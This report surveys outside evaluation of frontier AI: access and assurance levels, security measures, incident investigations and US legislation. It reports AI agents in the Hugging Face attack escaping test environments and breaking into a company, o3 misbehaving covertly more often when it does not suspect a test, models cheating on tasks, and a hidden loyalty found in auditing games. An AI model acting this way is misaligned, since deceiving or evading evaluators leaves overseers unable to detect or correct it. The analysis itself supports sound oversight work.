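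Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data. But when an evaluator tests a closed model through an API, the questions pass through the developer's computers. A developer that could recognise them might treat them differently, which is a problem that theorists have studied in work on manipulated audits. Gray Swan also has ties to the industry it ranks. The Future of Life Institute lists Gray Swan's testing platform among those that OpenAI used for GPT-5.

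### Government tests of Chinese models

When a model's weights are open, evaluators can run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot see the questions, swap the model or close an account. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several Chinese open-weight models. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. NIST, the agency that hosts CAISI, reported that in an earlier evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for US models.

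CAISI and UK AISI tested another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, soon after its release on 16 July 2026. They published their results on 23 July, four days before the weights were due to be released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests of hacking ability.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining full control of a program by exploiting a known flaw | 0 of 41 cases | 20 of 41 cases |
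| Attacking a simulated company network | 17 of 32 steps | 28.5 of 32 steps |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying either kind of task. The network had no defenders, so the result shows that the model can attack small, weakly protected systems but not whether it can attack well-guarded ones. The agencies could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted.

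The comparison depended on cooperation, because the agencies tested the closed US models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which the public versions do not allow. If they had used the public versions, refusals might have made the US models look less capable than they are and the gap with Kimi K3 look smaller.

### Which questions each kind of access can answer

| Question | Access that can answer it | Example |
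|---|---|---|
| How often does a released model cheat on set tasks? | Public access | Gray Swan's tracker |
| Do a released model's safeguards stop harmful requests? | Public access | Kimi K3 |
| What can a model do without its safeguards? | Open weights, or a special version from the developer | DeepSeek V4 Pro; GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Do the final safeguards work before launch? | The launch version, with enough time to test it | UK AISI lacked this for GPT-5.5 |
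| What have agents done inside a company, and why? | Transcripts, message logs and staff | The Hugging Face investigation |
| Did training cause the behaviour? | Training records, and ideally the model | OpenAI has examined this itself |

Anyone with an account can repeat a public test and publish the result, and a developer cannot quietly withdraw from one. But outsiders can run these tests only after a model's release, and never on models that a company keeps for itself. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so no public test would have covered it.

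Training records remain the largest gap. METR does not list training data among the materials it received in any of these engagements, although in auditing games, checking that data exposed a hidden loyalty that querying the model mostly missed. For gpt-oss, METR received a description of the data used in OpenAI's retraining experiments, but evaluators cannot search a description for examples that might have taught the model to misbehave.

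## Proposals for giving frontier evaluators more access

The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define it, and elsewhere developers mostly decide for themselves what access to give. In 2026, researchers proposed definitions of appropriate access, security experts listed ways to give outsiders access to a model without losing control of it, and members of the US Congress drafted bills that would require outside evaluation.

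### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a developer can vary: access to the model, information about it, and time. It combines these into three levels and matches each level to a standard named in the Code.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
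|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, chain of thought, earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only version, filters off | Topics in the training data, system prompt, safeguards and their performance | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also further training on the evaluator's data, word probabilities, responses of the safety filters | Also how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
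| AL3 | Also activations, gradients and the filters themselves | Also a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

The levels would make developers' announcements easier to compare. Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum for frontier models under the Code, and UK AISI's three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 were far less time than AL1 calls for. Charnock and colleagues relied on public information, so their account of current practice may be incomplete. They found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days, but the Future of Life Institute lists xAI as having given more than five weeks.

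AL2 would let evaluators learn more from each query. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only collect answers needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An evaluator who can also see the probability of each word can calculate the one-in-1,000 figure directly. This advantage is smaller if the model could word the dangerous answer in many ways.

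Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle those that remain. But AL2 gives evaluators no more access to training data than AL1 does, so they still could not search it.

Papers have also begun to define the levels differently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopts the three levels but places the raw chain of thought and system prompts at AL2. A developer that shared both could therefore describe the same access as AL1 or AL2.

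### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels based on what an auditor can conclude. The levels cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

| Level | Access and duration | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Queries to several versions, some internal documents; weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that are hard to elicit; undisclosed models; concealment |
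| AAL-2 | Partial view of internals, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews; months | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3 | All models and records, with authority to examine anything; several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
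| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several separate teams; continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4, which are not yet feasible. AAL-4 might be necessary for uses such as checking that the United States and China are keeping to an agreement on AI safety.

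Deep access to a model doesn't guarantee a high level of assurance about the company. A developer could give evaluators AL3 access to one model while training another that it never mentioned.

The Hugging Face attack exposed a weakness that AAL-2 would partly address: a company can tell evaluators only about the misbehaviour it has noticed. If 1% of a company's agent transcripts show an escape from a test environment, an auditor who draws 300 transcripts at random has a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them. If the company picks the 300 by searching for incidents it already knows about, the sample may include none of the escapes it missed. Even with a random sample, the auditor would still have to recognise the escape in a very long transcript.

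Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without good reason. The terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report, by contrast, allowed a company to withdraw without public notice.

Many of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that would carry out or promote such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and AVERI, the institute that led the work. They have relevant experience, but their organisations would also benefit from more demand for audits.

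### The case for looking inside the model

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, makes a narrower argument based on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test and behave differently because of it. In an experiment with OpenAI, researchers edited the reasoning of the company's o3 model. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages.

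An evaluator who reads the chain of thought can tell that a model suspects it is being tested only if the model writes that suspicion down. Anthropic examined the internal activations of its Claude Mythos Preview and found unwritten signs of evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases and written signs in 0.8%. If the two figures are comparable, an evaluator who saw only the chain of thought would have missed about eight cases in nine.

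Apollo Research asks for a model's activations and raw chain of thought, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and permission to train the model further. It also proposes parity, meaning that outside evaluators would get the same kinds of access as the developer's own evaluators unless the developer could show that they didn't need it.

Parity avoids the need to rewrite a list of permitted tools whenever methods improve. On its own, it would require more from developers the more closely they study their models, so a developer that never examined its model's internals would have to provide little. Apollo Research also wants a minimum standard, which would limit this problem.

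The o3 result is good evidence that evaluators need more than chat access, but the experiment required editing the model's reasoning, not reading its activations. The Mythos Preview figures support access to activations more directly. It is less certain that outsiders would use that access well, because in the AuditBench experiment an AI investigator did worse with tools that used a model's internals than with the best tool that only sent queries.

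The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, is more cautious. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessment as a complement to internal testing that developers may use "where appropriate". The forum points out that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that repeating a developer's tests exactly can be expensive and may reveal trade secrets.

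The forum suggests that for a model far from dangerous capability levels, outsiders may need to confirm only selected parts of the developer's own assessment. But the developer usually decides how far away a model is by testing it. If those tests miss a dangerous ability, the model will qualify for the lighter check. A careful review of the methods might still catch the mistake, but new tests would be more likely to.

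### Keeping the model and the tests secure

Developers have good reasons to worry about security. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. An evaluator's notes on how to defeat a safety filter would help criminals, and an evaluator who works for several companies might carry one company's methods to another.

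Hurel and colleagues, working for the British defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, consulted 39 experts and rated the risks of different kinds of access. They judged the ability to alter a model's internals the most dangerous, and queries and test results the least. The ratings reflect expert judgement, and they acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. The closest real case they cite is from 2023, when Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model and the weights ended up on a public file-sharing network.

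The measures below come from their framework and from Charnock and colleagues.

| Worry | Measure | Effect on the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The model stays on the developer's servers, and evaluators use a special API or work on site | Evaluators depend on the developer's equipment |
| Copying a model through mass queries | The developer limits queries and reviews their pattern | The developer may learn what the tests are |
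| Leaks of methods or weaknesses | Confidentiality agreements; access only to what the task requires | Evaluators may be unable to publish or follow up a finding |
| Stolen logins and forgotten accounts | Security keys and automatic expiry | Little, if the access lasts long enough |

Keeping the weights on the developer's servers would have prevented a leak like LLaMA's, and evaluators could still study activations there. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Tlaie and Farrell, and both papers accept that deeper access increases both confidence in an evaluation and the risk of a leak.

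Reviewing queries is harder to reconcile with a good audit. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments that also stop the company from observing the tests. Secure chips might protect both sides. OpenMined has tried its software on such chips with Anthropic and UK AISI, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. Until the technology can handle larger systems, developers and evaluators will have to decide how much of their own material to show each other.

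### Embedded evaluators and many outside testers

An evaluator who works inside a company can read logs, question staff and follow up a surprising result the same day. A METR researcher who spent weeks at Anthropic could test monitoring software that outsiders cannot access. But few people can do this work, and they need the company's goodwill to return.

Independent testers can be far more numerous than an embedded team, and they bring different methods. Suppose an embedded team has a 60% chance of finding a fault, and ten independent testers each have a 20% chance. If the testers' chances are independent of each other, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them will find it. But outside testers can't reach a model that the company uses only internally. They are less dependent on any one company, although they still need accounts and, ideally, a safe harbour.

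Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor stay with a company for years and bring in specialists. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company but let its recent employees contribute to narrow technical tasks. They also want audit firms to avoid relying on one client for much of their income. Other industries often cap one client's share of a firm's fees at 10% or 15%. A firm with six equally large clients would get about 17% from each and exceed both caps, so an auditor that worked only for the few frontier developers could hardly comply.

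### Investigations after an incident

Soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, METR called on AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. Investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause.

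METR said investigators need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour to answer those questions. Ideally, they could also have the model retrained without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changed. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggested a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

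In the investigation that followed at OpenAI, the investigators had access to transcripts and interviews, but not to the main model or the training data. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called OpenAI's cooperation "an excellent precedent". A reader who commented on it praised the investigators' work but objected to OpenAI's terms. The reader wanted neutral investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has to US transport accidents, and thought the law should require this for incidents above a set severity if companies refused.

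A legal duty would stop a company from choosing the questions or refusing an investigation. It would not help with incidents that nobody has noticed. Hugging Face announced this break-in before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible, so an investigation scheme also needs a way for victims and employees to report incidents.

### Who should decide

Under voluntary agreements, the developer chooses the evaluators and the terms. This also applies to public evaluators if they lack legal powers. For example, UK AISI, a government body, could not verify the final safeguards of GPT-5.5.

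Brundage and colleagues propose leaving most audits to private organisations but creating an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. This new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also want research into ways to pay auditors that don't make them financially dependent on the companies they audit.

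The main bill in the US House is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026 with cosponsors from both parties. It would require independent audits and incident reports, and a developer's duties would depend on its size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the director of CAISI would license and oversee the auditors (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

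Fathom (2026), which supports independent verification of AI, called the bill the most complete federal framework for such verification so far. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the sponsors of the broader draft argued in an op-ed that one national standard was better than protections in only a few states. Critics objected that the draft would override state laws on model development for three years.

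In June, Anthropic called for mandatory independent testing of the most powerful models and for government authority to block dangerous ones, according to Quartz (2026). In October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the bill with the FRONTIER Act.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft |
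|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Licensed organisations | Organisations that register and certify themselves |
| Standards for evaluators | Yes | None, and the Commerce Department could not add them later |
| State laws on frontier AI | Mostly overridden | Mostly overridden; states also could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Hugging Face attack would probably not have met that threshold. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators.

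Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). If the rule works as described, an evaluator that found such a risk in the first week of a three-month assessment would have no duty to report it until the end.

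Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. Hashim shares these concerns but considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and models that escape containment.

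Anthropic defended the proposals as "sensible policies". After the criticism, its head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. The revision would not change the rules on who may evaluate, but he suggested that future proposals would address some of the other objections.

Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune have been working on a separate bill. Sources told Gold in September that it was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027 (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, Anthropic had earlier objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions, while pressing for companies to disclose risks publicly.

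Some states have gone further than California and New York. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which requires independent audits, and a Massachusetts proposal would require evaluations every four months (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*). Either federal proposal would override the Illinois law. Whether evaluators would benefit from that change depends on what the federal rules let them see, because a licence determines who may audit a company but not which models, records and staff the auditor can reach.
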